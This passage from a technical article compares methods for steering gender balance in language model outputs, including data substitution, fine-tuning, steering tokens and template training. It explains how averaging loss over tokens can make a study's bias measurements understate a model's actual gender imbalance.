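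The study also shows that a model can reach a target while the rest of its output gets much worse. An older method that equalises the model's internal attention to male and female words removed at least 95% of the deviation, but it raised one model's error in predicting ordinary words from 0.48 to 10.8. Shrestha and Srinivasan's own parity training raised this error by 2% to 15%, depending on the model and text.

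Another comparison is counterfactual data substitution, which replaces gendered words and names in the training texts. A passage about a male engineer becomes one about a female engineer, for example. If a program swaps each passage with probability s, the share of women in the texts changes from f to:

f(1 − s) + (1 − f)s

Swapping the genders in half of the passages about a profession always makes the share of women 50%. Swapping a different fraction could, in principle, produce a different share. For example, if women made up 18% of the lawyers in the texts, swapping 36% of the passages about lawyers would raise their share to 41%. But this calculation describes the training texts, and the model may not copy their balance exactly.

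Bartl, Nissim and Gatt tested the substitution method on a BERT model in 2020. The gap between male and female association scores fell by 92% for mostly male jobs, 58% for mostly female jobs and 68% for balanced ones. Shrestha and Srinivasan quote these figures without repeating the experiment. Their own reductions are larger, but the two studies measure bias differently, so comparing the percentages doesn't prove that template training works better.

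### Why do two studies disagree about the same models?

For Llama and Qwen chat models, Shrestha and Srinivasan found almost no deviation from parity even before training, while Jiang and colleagues found large deviations in two of the same models. The most likely reason is that the sentence-based measure averages the loss over a sentence's tokens, which moves every share closer to one half.

Shrestha and Srinivasan say that their sentence loss reflects perplexity, which is based on such an average. If a sentence has n tokens, averaging changes the odds between its male and female versions to:

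measured odds = (actual odds)^(1/n)

This has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to n. The table below uses published results for a rough check. It applies the formula for an eight-token sentence to the average imbalance that Jiang and colleagues found in answers about American jobs. The last column converts Shrestha and Srinivasan's bias scores of 0.002 and 0.0008 into the shares they imply.

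| Model | Larger gender share in direct answers | Same share after averaging over 8 tokens | Share implied by the sentence-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 54% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 56% | 53% |

Averaging alone could therefore hide almost all of the imbalance. The close match for Qwen is partly luck, because the two studies used different jobs and prompts, and sentences vary in length.

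The labour-statistics scores support the same conclusion. A model that assigned women to exactly 50% of positions in every job would have a bias score of 0.184 for a job in which 10% of workers are women. Five models with 3 to 72 billion parameters all scored between 0.164 and 0.199 for the mostly male jobs. Such different models would be unlikely to score so similarly if the measure captured their actual preferences.

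The disagreement isn't fully explained by one study reading probabilities and the other counting answers, because Jiang and colleagues also read the probabilities of "Male" and "Female" directly, and Llama-3.1-8B was still 26 percentage points from parity on American jobs. The template sentences also state the gender before the job, so they don't require the model to choose a gender for a worker whose job is given.

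If the loss averages over tokens, it also distorts training. To reach a measured split of 90 to 10 with eight-token sentences, the actual odds would have to be 9⁸ to one, or about 43 million to one. Shrestha and Srinivasan reduced the bias score for mostly male jobs from 0.181 to 0.069 in Llama-3.1-8B. For a job with 10% women, a score of 0.069 corresponds to a measured share of about 32% women, but the actual odds would be nearly 400 to one in favour of men. A model that appeared to be halfway to the labour-statistics target could therefore write about women far too rarely. Shrestha and Srinivasan didn't test the trained models on free writing, so it is unclear whether this happened.

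### Comparing the methods

The results in the table come from different models and measures, so small differences between methods mean little.

| Method | What it needs | Which target it can reach | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Only the prompt | Any in principle, but it often misses | Pronoun gaps, direct questions, image descriptions and stories |
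| Verbalized sampling | Several answers per request and a way to choose one | No set target, only more variety | Poems, stories, jokes and other tasks, with no gender target |
| Program that draws the gender and adds it to the request | Control over every request | Any share | Short biographies |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | The model's parameters and examples in the target proportions | Parity within 5 to 9 points; labour statistics within 12 to 25 | Direct questions; almost no effect on gender in stories |
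| Preference training (DPO) | The model's parameters and pairs of answers | Neither parity nor labour statistics | Direct questions and stories |
| Steering tokens | The model's parameters and vocabulary | Parity within 5 to 10 points; labour statistics within 7 to 16 | Direct questions; almost no effect on gender in stories |
| Training on template sentences | The model's parameters and paired sentences | Equal associations in BERT models; labour statistics only partly | Short sentences about 45 held-out professions |
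| Counterfactual data substitution | The model's parameters and texts with swapped genders | Parity, only partly | Short sentences with a BERT model |
| CGM | The model's parameters and a gender detector | Any share between 0% and 100%; removed up to 94% of the measured imbalance at parity | Children's stories about eight trained and six held-out professions |
| Khalifa and colleagues' method (GDC) | The model's parameters and a gender detector | Any share in principle; reached 36.7% women with a target of 50% | Short biographies |
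| Disabling neurons | Access to the model's internal activity | Neutral text, with little gain over an instruction | Rewritten sentences |
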